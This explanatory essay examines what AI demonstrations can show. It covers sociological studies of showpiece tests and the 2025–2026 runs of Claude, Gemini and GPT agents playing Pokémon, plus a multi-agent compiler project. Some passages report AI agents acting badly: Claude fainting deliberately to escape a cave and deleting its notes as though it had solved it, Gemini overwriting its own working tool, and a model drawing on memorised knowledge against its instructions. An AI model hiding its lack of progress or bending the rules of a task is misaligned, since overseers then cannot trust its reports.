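# How People Read AI Demonstrations: What Showpiece Successes and Visible Failures Say About AI Progress

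## What an AI demonstration is and what it can be evidence for

An AI demonstration is a public showing of an AI system doing one chosen task. Its organizers expect, or at least hope, that it will work. Eckel, Ernst and Schröter observe in *Tech* (2023), a collection of essays on technology demonstrations, that the public's picture of AI depends heavily on such events. Yet two people can watch the same demonstration and reach opposite views of how far the technology has advanced.

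For more than a month in early 2025, viewers of the streaming site Twitch could watch Claude, a chatbot from the company Anthropic, play *Pokémon Red*, a children's game nearly thirty years old. Claude played slowly, looking at the screen and writing a paragraph about what it meant to do before each button press. In areas with a maze-like layout, it sometimes went round in circles for days. In a cave called Mt. Moon, it let all its creatures faint on purpose, because the game then returns the player to a safe building nearby. It then deleted its notes on the cave, as if it had found its way through. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* called the whole thing "not a very convincing showcase". David Hershey, the Anthropic employee who led the project, did not dispute what had happened in the cave but counted the project a success. He said this version of Claude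 was the first where "you could squint and see signs of life".

Claude, like OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, is a language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text, and often images, to predict and produce text. On its own, a language model only answers what people type. To play a game, it has to work as an agent, which means that other software, called the harness, runs it in a loop where it picks an action, sees the result and picks again. The harness supplies the tools, the memory, the instructions and the model's view of the task. In Hershey's project, it handled a fair amount of the task. Claude read pixel art badly, so Hershey gave it an overlay to help it interpret the game world and a way to read the game's memory directly in case it misjudged the screen.

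Researchers who want to compare many systems usually prefer a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. It gives each system a score, but the scores mean little to people outside the field. Anyone can follow a demonstration, though it usually shows only one system on one occasion.

### The train and the flask

Sociologists of science were arguing about what demonstrations prove long before chatbots existed. In his 1988 article "Public Experiments and Displays of Virtuosity", Harry Collins distinguished experiments from demonstrations. People run an experiment because they do not yet know the result, which at the edge of knowledge is often messy and open to dispute. The organisers of a demonstration already know the result, have rehearsed it, and display it to convince others.

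Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board moved spent nuclear fuel by rail in heavy steel containers called flasks, and the public did not like it. So on 17 July 1984, on a test track at Old Dalby in Leicestershire, the Board ran a driverless 140-tonne locomotive with three carriages into a 48-tonne flask lying across the rails, at about 100 miles per hour. Guests watched from stands, with box lunches and a running commentary, and millions more saw it on television, as the sociologists Collins and Pinch recount in *Crash!* (2002). The flask held, and lost only 0.29 of its 100 pounds per square inch of pressure, according to ANS Nuclear Cafe's *A look back at 1984 U.K. spent fuel flask test* (2020). Sir Walter Marshall, the Board's chairman, said on camera that the public had asked to "see you actually do it", and that anyone not convinced by this would not be convinced by anything.

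The Board had prepared the crash carefully. CEGB's *Nuclear Fuel Flask Train Crash* (1984), the brochure and data pack for its guests, gave the purpose of the day as "to demonstrate its confidence in the transport of spent nuclear fuel" and predicted the crash down to fractions of a second. The Board's engineers had first calculated that a high-speed train at 125 miles per hour would hit a flask with about half the peak force of the standard regulatory test, a drop of nine metres onto an unyielding surface. They then calculated that the heavier locomotive at 90 miles per hour would be equivalent to the high-speed train. Finally, they built a scale model of the locomotive's front end, designed to hit a model flask at least as hard as the calculations required, and crashed it repeatedly. The containment stayed intact and no water leaked in any of the tests, though in most of them a lifting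 pin on the lid sheared off.

In March 1984, engineers had dropped a full-size flask from the regulatory nine metres. It passed, as Tso, Vince and Young (2007) report in *Smash Hit! Magnox Lesson for Today*. On the Board's own figures, the train would hit its flask roughly half as hard as the ground had hit the one dropped four months earlier.

None of this makes the crash a trick. A public body that aims a train at its own flask on live television must be fairly sure of its calculations, and viewers can reasonably treat that confidence as some evidence. Most of the evidence, though, was in the calculations and the models, which few viewers ever saw. For the engineers, the crash was also partly an experiment. The flask carried 24 channels of instruments, including accelerometers and strain gauges on the lid bolts, and Tso and colleagues explain that the engineers wanted to compare the regulatory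 tests with a realistic severe accident. Collins's two categories can both apply to a single event, depending on who is watching and how much they already know.

It is harder to get from "this flask survived this train" to "the transport of nuclear fuel is safe", which is the conclusion Marshall wanted the public to draw. Collins and Pinch, in the introduction to *The Golem at Large*, call the conclusions that people drew from such crash tests "less clear than they appeared". This is partly because of details that no television viewer would think to ask about. For instance, the Board had taken the wheel assemblies off the flask's wagon before the crash, although according to its calculations the wagon had little effect on the peak force. A bigger reason is the accidents that nobody staged. A survey of the railway routes found rock outcrops, tunnel mouths and 937 bridges that carried the flask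 trains. Surveyors visited 77 of the bridges and found that 55 were higher than nine metres, the tallest at 50. Footage of a locomotive hitting a flask on flat ground is poor evidence about whether a flask would survive a fall from one of those bridges.

The Board had studied these hazards and how likely they were. The crash was one part of a four-year programme that cost about £4 million. Staff and contractors wrote up the programme in 21 papers for an engineering seminar in 1985. Any good case for the safety of the flasks was in those papers. Tso and colleagues remark that people remember the crash better than the programme.

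Collins and Pinch use the term "evidential context" for the way one test result can look positive or negative depending on the question people bring to it. The cave in *Pokémon Red* is a good example. Anyone who asks whether Claude can play the game sees it fail at a maze. Hershey was asking whether the new version would drop a mistaken assumption sooner than the old ones, which he said "would kind of go on doing that forever". For that question, a few hours of mistakes followed by a change of plan was good news. Collins and Pinch also hold that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that technical disputes look simple from far away and direct experience often leaves people less sure of what is right.

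### What a demonstration does for the people in the room

Even if demonstrations prove much less than they seem to, companies keep putting them on partly because they also serve other purposes. The sociologist Rosental (2019), in *Formuler des promesses technologiques à l’aide de démos*, treats them as an important means of making promises about a technology and winning support for those promises.

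He later attended a one-day investment summit in Jerusalem in 2020, with more than 23,000 registered participants, and describes it in a chapter for Eckel and colleagues. The demonstrations there had a use for nearly everybody. Founders of young companies used them to find investors and clients. Investors used them to decide where to put money. Politicians could stand near them and look modern, and journalists got pictures and grounds for reporting that something had happened. One session had the title "Demo Theater: No Pitches, just Wow", and the organisers promised popcorn. Rosental's point is not that the devices were fake. An audience can be interested, impressed and ready to invest without anybody having established how well the thing works. (He also notes that "public demonstration" can mean a mathematical proof on a blackboard as well as a sales show, and some of the prestige of the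 proof probably rubs off on the show.)

A famous AI demonstration took place in 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go. Eckel and colleagues describe the match as a demonstration "wrapped as a competition", and credit it with shaping what the public thought artificial neural networks could do. Neural networks are the layered mathematical structures that AlphaGo and today's language models run on. After the match, their proponents felt entitled to call them the most important technology of the century. They may turn out to be right, but that claim goes well beyond what the match showed.

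### Four claims that one success may seem to support

People who argue from a demonstration tend to run several claims together. At least four are worth keeping apart:

- **Possibility:** the system can do this at all. One genuine success is enough, which is why people call it an existence proof.
- **Reliability:** the system succeeds most of the time when somebody gives it the same kind of task again.
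- **Transfer:** the skill carries over to other tasks, including ones that the organisers did not choose.
- **Pace:** progress is fast, so that what looks clumsy today will soon look ordinary.

At the Jerusalem summit, presenters showed a device that turned a household Wi-Fi box into a kind of radar. It could detect an old man's fall and automatically call his family and the emergency services. If the demonstration was genuine, it gave the audience good evidence that a Wi-Fi box can detect a fall, but almost none about what share of falls the device would miss, or how often it would call an ambulance because somebody had dropped heavily onto a sofa. Detecting a fall in a bedroom behind two brick walls is also a different task from detecting one on an open stage. The audience could not tell from the demonstration whether the device had taken one year or fifteen to develop.

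Each of the wider claims needs its own evidence. A claim about reliability requires counting successes over many attempts, which is hard when people have not agreed on what a success is. Collins and Pinch describe the case of the Patriot missile, which American forces used in the Gulf War of 1991 to shoot down Iraqi Scud missiles. Early reports gave it a perfect record. As American government agencies looked more carefully, the estimate fell to 60 per cent, then to 25, then to 9, and finally to one Scud in Saudi Arabia and perhaps one in Israel. The late figures include only the hits investigators could be confident about, so the true number may have been higher. If observers can disagree this widely about whether a warhead blew up, they will also disagree about whether a chatbot "handled" a cave.

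Judging the pace of progress requires a comparison over time. Hershey could make one, unlike the Twitch audience, because he had set successive versions of Claude to the same game. In the earliest attempts, it was a big deal when Claude got the hero out of his own house and found the professor who starts the story. Reaching Mt. Moon was a considerable advance on that, even though Claude got lost there. But the comparison doesn't cleanly measure Claude's improvement, because Hershey also spent many hours adjusting the software along the way, and his adjustments may explain some of the advance.

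### Runs that can fail in public

Hershey's Twitch stream had an open outcome, and across several runs Claude did not finish the game. He told Engadget that he could easily have programmed a route for Claude to follow, but that this would only have tested how well Claude carries out rigid instructions, and "We all knew that." A scripted stream would have been a much better show, and a demonstration in Collins's strict sense, with a known result and an audience to impress. Hershey also gave an experimenter's reason, which was to see how Claude copes when it has to work at something for a very long time.

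The stream was still a show, because Anthropic's staff picked the game, built the harness, and decided when to reset a run and when to let the public watch. According to Engadget, the early attempts circulated only on an internal message channel, and the company had no plan to publish them. By the time of the public stream, a version of Claude could make some progress. This is a mild selection effect, the distortion that arises when an audience sees only the best of many attempts (or, on social media, only the worst).

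Livestreams and other open-ended runs fall somewhere between Collins's two categories. The boundary was never sharp, since a rehearsed event can go wrong too. When Tesla presented its Cybertruck in 2019, a metal ball broke the supposedly bullet-proof glass in front of the cameras. The categories differ in how likely the organisers think failure is, and how much of it they are prepared to let people see. An observer learns more from a success that might easily not have happened than from one the organisers had secured beforehand. A long stream also includes the hours between successes, so a patient viewer can form a rough idea of reliability, which isn't possible from a two-minute clip. For this reason, some researchers now set agents long, messy tasks and judge them by reading what the agents did, an approach called open-world evaluation.

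Failures are harder to interpret when the outcome of a demonstration is open. This is an example of what Collins and Pinch call the experimenter's regress, in which people cannot be sure they have run a test properly until they know what the right result would have been. The Board knew what a sound flask should do when a train hit it, but nobody knew how far a language model of early 2025 ought to get in *Pokémon Red*. Claude's difficulty seeing the screen was one of the main reasons for its struggles, so the days of circling may have come from poor planning or from misreading the screen, and a viewer on Twitch could not tell which.

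## Language models playing Pokémon, 2025 to 2026

After Claude's stream in early 2025, Hershey had successive versions of Claude play the same game, and none finished it until May 2026. By then, Gemini and GPT models had finished it or one of its sequels using other people's harnesses. Optimists and sceptics mostly agree on what happened, since nearly all of it was streamed publicly.

### What the game asks of a player

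*Pokémon Red* and *Pokémon Blue*, which differ only in a few of their creatures, date from 1996. The player catches creatures, trains them, and wins eight badges by beating eight gym leaders, then faces the Elite Four, which TechRadar describes as four increasingly difficult trainers. Fights are turn-based and played through menus. Language models handled them fairly well from the start but had far more trouble navigating. The caves, forests and buildings between towns are laid out as mazes, and in the last cave, Victory Road, the player has to push boulders onto switches to open the way.

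The game also requires players to remember errands for a long time. *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Saffron City, where thirsty guards block the gates. The player can get past by bringing them a drink from a vending machine on the roof of a department store in another city. People have to find this out by exploring.

On each pass through the loop, the harness sends the model a new screenshot and some text, and the model reasons in writing before it names a button. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* (2026) describes how this left Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the version in the first public stream, "essentially blind" between frames. It also couldn't hear when its character bumped into a tree. Even a clear still image is hard to read, because the model has to work out what a few coloured squares stand for. In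 NYU Tandon's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge*, the games researcher Julian Togelius names "What do these pixels mean?" as the first hurdle.

Julian Bradshaw followed the streams closely and published accounts of them for more than a year. In *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* (2025), he listed the help Claude had by April 2025. Besides the overlay and the data from the game's memory, the harness gave Claude general gameplay advice and a navigation tool that walked the character to any reachable spot on the screen. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, the harness regularly replaced older history with a summary, and Claude kept notes in files for later use. A second copy of Claude, the critic, occasionally reviewed the first one's work.

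### Claude 3.7 Sonnet gets stuck

Hershey told The Information that Claude 3.0 could not get the game going and that 3.5 showed "glimmers of hope". When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it published a chart of the model's progress in the game as one of its benchmarks.

In *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (2025), written less than two weeks into the stream, Bradshaw compared the chart with what viewers were seeing. On its second run, Claude took 78 hours to get out of Mt. Moon. It then won its second badge but got stuck because it never worked out that it had to talk to a character called Bill. Hershey's team abandoned the run at about 35,000 actions, an action being one pass around the loop. Bradshaw estimated that 10,000 actions took Claude about 40 hours, which would put the run at about 140 hours for perhaps a quarter of the game. He put the average human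 time for the whole game at 26 hours, using a website that collects players' completion times. A commenter doubted that this figure represents the average person, and Bradshaw conceded that it leans towards people who play a lot of games. Even if the average were 40 hours, Claude would be far slower.

The third run lasted much longer but got little further. By 19 April, it had taken more than 215,000 actions and had been stuck for weeks. The next four versions of Claude (Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5) reached the same obstacles faster but did not get past them.

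### Gemini and GPT finish first

On 28 March 2025, Joel Zhang, a software developer unaffiliated with Google, started a stream of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro playing *Pokémon Blue*. The model finished the game on 2 May, after 813 hours, according to Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

Zhang's harness gave more help than Hershey's. According to Google's description, reprinted in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), it provided data from the game's memory and used a second Gemini to criticise the first every 25 turns. It also had two helpers, both copies of Gemini with specialised instructions, one for finding paths and one for the boulder puzzles. Gemini also received a text map of its surroundings, which mattered a good deal because neither Gemini nor Claude could read the screen well. Bradshaw thought that Claude arguably had the better navigation tool. A commenter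 disagreed, saying that Claude's tool reached only what was on screen, while Gemini's could cross half a map that it had already explored.

Zhang also said openly that he was still building the harness while Gemini played. On 14 April he added the pathfinding helper, which Gemini used to get through a maze in the Team Rocket Hideout. He told Gemini that, because of a bug in the game, it had to talk to a certain character twice to get a key. When somebody asked him why Gemini was doing so much better than Claude, he said he thought it had a "better framework."

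He then ran the game again from 22 May, this time without touching the harness, and Gemini finished in 406.5 hours. It is tempting to credit the finished harness with halving the time, but Zhang had also moved to a newer version of the model. (In 2014, thousands of Twitch viewers typing commands at the same time took about 392 hours to finish *Red*.)

Later in 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 finished *Red* in 6,470 steps. Its successor, GPT-5.1, finished the longer sequel *Crystal* in 9,454 steps and 108 hours, only about three times as long as a person needs. GPT-5.1's harness was fairly simple but included a good map.

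Zhang, meanwhile, was giving Gemini less help. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how he dropped the ready-made helpers after *Blue* and gave the model general tools for writing its own programs and instructions. With these, Gemini finished a harder fan-made version called *Yellow Legacy* in August 2025 and *Crystal* in November. But at one point in *Yellow Legacy*, it deleted a working menu tool, wrote a new one, added a note to trust the new one, and then called it in the wrong format for 1,003 turns, or about three and a half hours. Around March 2026, Gemini finished *Blue* again in a harness roughly comparable to Claude's, without the text map or any ready-made helpers, though it could still write small programs to find its way.

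### Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7

Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, was the first Claude to get past the old obstacles. It recognised doors and gyms as soon as they appeared, kept much better notes, and crossed Mt. Moon in about 1,000 steps. But at one gym, where it only needed to cut down a tree to get in, it spent four days, or about 8,000 steps, walking around the outside looking for an entrance.

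Opus 4.5 then reached Silph Co., an office tower with many floors. To get through, the player needs a key card that lies on the ground in an out-of-the-way room. Opus 4.5 had somehow come to treat items on the ground as worthless. It rarely noticed the card, and when it did, it usually mistook it for an unimportant character. It went up and down the building for weeks before it picked up the card, for no apparent reason. The whole game up to that point had taken 29,000 steps, and Silph Co. took another 50,000.

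Claude got through the next area, a safari park that viewers had been dreading, in only 8,000 steps. It then needed 112,000 steps to find the key in a mansion on Cinnabar Island, where switches open some barriers and close others. Claude could not keep track of which switch did what, and it relied on wrong conclusions it had written into its notes. At around 230,000 steps it was stuck on the boulders in Victory Road, and Hershey restarted the game with Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026.

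Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps. It solved the first boulder puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach, a method that stops being practical in the larger rooms that follow. There it stayed for months. (Viewers still disagree about whether it could not see the switches or saw them and took no interest.)

For Opus 4.7, Hershey added one tool for zooming in on part of the screen and another for storing screenshots for later reference. He had already removed the harness's critic and many of its hints about how to read the picture. Opus 4.7 could see the switches without zooming in. It was also lucky to have thrown away an item that teaches the move Dig. Earlier versions of Claude kept using Dig to escape from caves when they got confused, losing their progress each time. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 solved the boulder puzzles, beat the Elite Four after a few attempts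 and finished *Red*.

### Fable 5 plays from screenshots alone

A month later, on 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and announced that the model had finished *FireRed*, a 2004 remake of *Red*, with "a minimal, vision-only harness", meaning one without maps, navigation aids or data from the game's memory. The company published a time-lapse video of the run.

Anthropic did not publish the harness, number of steps, cost or number of attempts for its Pokémon run, as Qingze Hu complains in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026). Hu therefore built a harness of about 800 lines. On each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes and could press up to about five buttons. Every 20 turns, the harness replaced the history with the model's own summary. Hu used a Chinese fan translation of *FireRed* because that was the copy Hu had.

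Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40, and had reached the road to Mt. Moon when Hu stopped the run at 2,000 turns. This is good evidence that the model can play from screenshots, which earlier Claudes could hardly do. It is a rather weak test of the full claim, because it was a single run that covered one of eight badges and ended before any of the places where other models had got stuck. Hu estimates that a complete game would take tens of thousands of turns and cost in the low thousands of dollars. That looks optimistic, because the 2,000 turns covered about 19 minutes on the game's own clock. At that rate, a 25-hour game would need nearly 160,000 turns and cost about $5,800.

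The table lists the main runs, with the figures as the people involved reported them.

| Model | Game | Period | Result | Reported length | Help from the harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, second run | *Red* | early 2025 | abandoned with two badges | about 35,000 actions | overlay, memory data, navigation tool, critic |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | *Blue* | March to May 2025 | finished | about 106,500 steps, 813 hours | memory data, text map, helpers; changed during the run |
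| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run | *Blue* | from May 2025 | finished | 36,801 steps, 406.5 hours | the same kind of help, now fixed |
| GPT-5 | *Red* | 2025 | finished | 6,470 steps | OpenAI model in a separate harness |
| GPT-5.1 | *Crystal* | late 2025 | finished | 9,454 steps, 108 hours | map and good instructions |
| Gemini 3 Pro | *Crystal* | November 2025 | finished | about 424.5 hours | tools for building its own helpers |
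| Claude Opus 4.5 | *Red* | winter 2025–26 | stuck in Victory Road | about 230,000 steps | thinner than for 3.7 Sonnet |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | *Red* | from February 2026 | stuck in Victory Road | about 30,000 steps to get there | similar |
| Gemini | *Blue* | around March 2026 | finished | – | no text map or ready-made helpers |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | *Red* | to May 2026 | finished | – | zoom and stored screenshots added |
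| Claude Fable 5 | *FireRed* | announced June 2026 | finished, according to Anthropic | unpublished | screenshots only |

### Why the step counts do not compare

A step is one pass around the loop, and each harness lets the model do a different amount in one pass. With a good pathfinder, one step can take the character across a cave, while the same walk may take thirty steps without one. Ranking the models by the step counts in the table would put GPT-5 far ahead, but the ranking would partly reflect these differences between harnesses.

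The problem also affects comparisons between versions of Claude. Hershey let Opus 4.7 queue up longer sequences of button presses than its predecessors, and some close followers of the stream suspect that it needed more presses than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress. He presumably allowed this because the newer model could be trusted with it, and the same freedom might only have let the older models make mistakes faster. In Hu's run, Fable 5 averaged 3.3 presses per call. Karten and Zhang's team avoid the problem by counting every button press, so pressing A twice and then Down counts as three whether the model sends the presses together or separately.

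Hours are no better as a measure, because they depend on how fast a company's servers run and how much the model writes before it acts. The published figures can also be hard to reconcile. One figure for Gemini 3 Pro is about 424.5 hours for *Crystal*, while *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) gives 173 hours without naming the game.

Luck also plays a large part. Gemini once failed the safari park because its bag was full and it couldn't accept an item it needed. Claude's time in Mt. Moon varied greatly between attempts. Bradshaw estimated that a proper test would need at least ten complete games per model, which might have taken a year, and there would be new models to test by then.

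In one of a few fairer comparisons, Karten and Zhang's team ran Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro through *Crystal* in the same harness, and the newer model reached similar early milestones in about half the turns. The widest gap came at a lighthouse with pits in the floor. Gemini 3 Pro avoided the pits as dangerous until it had tried its safer options, then stepped into one and found the way forward. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept acting on wrong assumptions and took 16,403 turns to win the badge it was seeking.

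The same researchers tested different harnesses on the same game, with at least three runs of each combination. In *Pokémon Emerald*, a Pro version of Gemini 3 with only screenshots, a text map of the visible area and buttons reached 98 per cent of the milestones up to the third gym, at a median cost of $215. When the model also had a harness that it kept rewriting as it played, it reached all of them for $130. The smallest model, Flash-Lite, did worse with this self-written harness than without it. The value of a harness therefore depends on the model, which makes it hard to subtract the harness's share from a result.

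### How much the models already knew

Unlike a person playing *Red* for the first time, a language model already knows the plot, because its training text includes walkthroughs, wikis and decades of discussion. Ashok and colleagues asked several models how to progress in different Pokémon games. The models gave nearly perfect answers for *Red* and *Crystal*, but recovered less than 30 per cent of the steps for *Brown* and *Prism*, two little-known fan-made games.

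The researchers then had an agent running on Gemini 3.6 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model than Google's flagship, play both kinds of game. In *Red*, the agent planned from the first frame to leave town to trigger a scene with a character called Professor Oak. Within 100 passes around the loop, it had chosen a creature, won a battle, reached the next town and collected a parcel for Oak. Then its notes proved inadequate, and it kept trying to choose a first creature when it already had one. In *Brown*, the same agent wandered in and out of houses in the starting town and never left. It needed to walk south to the next town, where that game's professor lives. A longer run with a stronger model would be useful. *Brown* may also simply have a less obvious opening, although the researchers saw the same pattern with *Crystal* and *Prism*.

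Hu found something similar in Fable 5's logs. The model had instructions, in capitals, not to rely on what it remembered of Pokémon games. But at turn 78 it wrote in its notes that it would have to collect "Oak's Parcel" in the next city, 141 turns before the game first mentioned a parcel. The notes used the English names, although the screen was in Chinese. In Hu's view, the model couldn't avoid having these expectations, but it checked them against the screen, so it wasn't exactly disobeying.

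Hu also tried Fable 5 on *Crystal*, where it failed three times to get across an early road, and attributed this to weaker memories of that game. This part of the argument is less convincing, because the money ran out after 763 turns and the models that Ashok and colleagues questioned knew the steps of *Crystal* about as well as those of *Red*. If Fable 5 resembles those models, something other than memory must have stopped it from getting across.

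The models have memorised mostly the plot and the rough location of things. They seem to have memorised little about how to solve a particular boulder puzzle or which switch opens which barrier, and Claude lost months on those problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could recall the story of *Red* but still spent 78 hours in Mt. Moon. Memorised knowledge therefore makes any single result look better than it would in an unfamiliar game, but it explains less of the improvement from one Claude to the next. It still explains some of that improvement, because Gemini's first run got past Cerulean City, where early Claude runs had been stuck, largely by recalling that a tree on the east side could be cut down, and later Claudes recalled that too.

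### Bradshaw's change of judgement

In March 2025, Bradshaw wrote that Claude reasoned well from moment to moment but lacked executive function, the ability to set, rank and maintain goals. He took the stream as a sign that recent progress was still far from what a real AI revolution would need. He felt that "some new paradigm is yet required" for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do) to arrive within two years.

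By April, Bradshaw suspected that poor vision might be the main obstacle, and that both Claude and Gemini would do far better if they could understand the images. In December, he published an account of Opus 4.5 by a friend who had watched much of the stream. It described a substantial improvement, especially in vision and note-taking, but still compared Claude to a person who cannot form new memories and relies on written notes. The account of Opus 4.7's victory in May 2026, again written mostly by the friend and edited by Bradshaw, attributed the win to small improvements that had added up rather than to a breakthrough in any single version. Better vision happened to be the last improvement Claude needed to finish the game.

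Claude finished the game without the new paradigm that Bradshaw had felt was missing. His March 2025 claim was about general intelligence, so finishing one game doesn't refute it. But the stream is now weaker evidence for that claim, since much of what had looked like a missing faculty went away once Claude had better vision and better notes.

In April 2025, Bradshaw had also said that to change his mind about the game itself, models would have to manage mostly without specialised tools and stop needing tens of thousands of confused steps to make moderate progress. GPT-5.1 met the second condition in *Crystal*, using a harness that included a map. Fable 5 met the first, if Anthropic's account is right, but the company has not published how many steps the model took.

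## The optimists' case: a first success shows what will soon be common

Whenever Anthropic has a new version of Claude, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher there, gives it a programming project that is probably too hard for it. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, he explains that he wants to see what language models "can just barely achieve today" so that people can prepare for what the models "will reliably achieve in the future". He assumes that models will come to do reliably what they can now barely do, and the optimists' case rests mainly on this assumption. If something works once, even with a lot of help and at great expense, optimists expect it to work nearly every time before long.

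"Optimist" here means somebody who expects AI to improve quickly, whether or not they welcome it. Carlini writes that his own result leaves him "feeling uneasy". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, expects faster progress than most people do and thinks it would probably kill everyone.

### One success, by a player nobody built for the game

One success, however slow or expensive, disproves the claim that no language model can do a task. It can also be reason enough to act, even if the success rate is unknown. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and take it through Apple's review process. The agent succeeded but made two errors, one of which a person had to fix. The researchers warned Apple a month before they published, because if one agent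 can get one app into the store, spammers may soon send thousands. The run cost about $1,000, but only $25 of that was for building and submitting the app. Nearly all the rest was spent on the agent checking whether Apple had replied.

Optimists then ask what kind of system had the success. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it ran on chips that engineers had designed for chess, and it could do nothing else. The match was no reason to expect much from computers in, say, accountancy. Claude was a different sort of player. Anthropic had not trained it specially for *Pokémon Red*, and Hershey told Engadget that his ideal was to give a model a game with "no preparation, no guidance" and let it work everything out. In his day job, he helps Anthropic's clients build agents, so what he learned about Claude's handling of long tasks was useful beyond the game.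 (His ideal was some way off, given the overlay and what Claude already knew about *Red*.)

The same contrast appears within a single card game, *Slay the Spire*. The player climbs a tower and builds up a deck of cards on the way, and chance decides much of what turns up, so memorising a route doesn't help. *Amber Eye*, by the pseudonymous programmer 8e9f, describes an engine that plays only this game. It started with almost no knowledge of the rules, played about 13.8 million practice games in a month on a desktop computer, and then won 90 of 100 games at the highest difficulty. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that general language models win at most 20 per cent of games at that difficulty. An optimist finds the 20 per cent more interesting, because those language models can also write software and do mathematics.

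### The slope and the level

Most people judge a demonstration by how good the performance was, and Claude's performance in Mt. Moon was poor. Optimists look at how much better each model does than the last one on the same task. If that improvement is steady, a poor performance now mainly means a longer wait for a good one.

Anthropic's chart of the Pokémon project compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with earlier versions in this way. Carlini made a similar comparison by giving each model in the Claude 4 family the same task, writing a compiler. The early models could barely produce a working one. Opus 4.5 wrote one that passed large test suites but failed on any large real program. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 wrote one that could compile the Linux operating system.

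Two or three results on one person's favourite task are rather weak evidence of a trend. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. For models not trained to do this, the figure is 6 points a year.

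Some optimists think that progress is now accelerating. Mowshowitz relays an investigation by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, which had unusual access to Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the difference. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and it relies on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at the public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. The public therefore has decent evidence of steady progress but has to take the acceleration largely on trust.

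### Unhobbling

The last part of the argument deals with failures. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that silly restrictions keep models from using abilities they already have, and that progress comes partly from removing those restrictions, which he called "unhobbling". Early chatbots, for instance, had to answer hard mathematics problems straight off, which most people couldn't do either. Letting models write out their working first made them much better at mathematics. Other restrictions include having no tools and no memory between sessions.

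On this view, people should respond to an embarrassing failure by asking what held the model back. Hershey told Engadget in early 2025 that a slightly better Claude with "a small, tiny set of skills" might simply beat the game, which would then no longer be an interesting test. Claude finally won in 2026 in roughly that way, with better vision and better notes.

The sequel to *Slay the Spire* may be another example. According to The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2*, leading models in one assessment won no games in any of five setups. Human players win only about 16 per cent of games on the lowest difficulty. A team at Alaya Lab and several universities suspected that the models were struggling with the record of past moves, which grows with every decision an ordinary agent makes. The team's agent never sees that record. Instead, the harness gives it a short new prompt for each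 decision, with fixed sections for information such as the rules and the moves currently allowed. This agent won three games out of ten on the lowest difficulty, and six out of ten when the team added a library of tactical tips. With only ten games per setup, luck could explain the difference between three and six, and the result of zero wins comes from a different team's test. Still, the agent's wins show that it was wrong to say models can't win this game.

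Unhobbling can be used to explain away any failure, because nobody can be sure that a handicap is removable until somebody has removed it. A fair test is to give the same model the help it supposedly lacks and see whether it improves. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports such a test with *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure wilderness exploration game that uses almost nothing but cards and text, so poor vision was not the main problem. Models played it up to 30 times in a row, were encouraged to take notes, and did not improve. Epoch then gave them a strategy guide with all the advice that an experienced player could think of. They reached between 2 and 3.5 more objectives out of 21, while an expert reaches about 20. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more. Letting the models run code or putting them in more polished harnesses made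 no significant difference.

For those models, the obvious handicaps explained only part of the gap. But the gap did not last long. Since the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Epoch AI has seen leading models score above the median human on average and occasionally match the best players. It has not reported that they learn from practice, and they may just start out better, as newer models already did in the July results. Unhobbling is hard to separate from improvement in the models themselves, since even the reasoning models involved new training as well as being allowed to reason before answering. The distinction may not matter to someone who only wants to predict what AI will do next year.

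### A C compiler for $20,000

Apart from the games, the optimists' favourite showpieces are two large pieces of software from early 2026. The first is Carlini's compiler, a program that translates code people write into instructions a processor can run. Carlini wanted one for the language C, written from scratch.

Sixteen copies of Opus 4.6 worked on the compiler in parallel for two weeks. The harness was crude. Each copy ran in an endless loop and claimed a job by writing a small text file, so that the others would leave it alone. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests, since Claude would otherwise solve the wrong problem. When the copies tried to compile Linux, all sixteen got stuck on the same bug, each fixing it and then overwriting the others' fixes. Carlini had GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the Linux files and left a random few to Claude's compiler. If Linux then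 failed to run, the fault had to be in those few files, so each copy could work on a different bug.

The project cost just under $20,000 and produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile Linux for three processor families, passed 99 per cent of most test suites, and could compile and run the game *Doom*. Claude had no internet access while it worked. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) had been struggling to find anything that Opus 4.6 could do that its predecessor couldn't, and he called the compiler the most convincing story so far about the new model's abilities.

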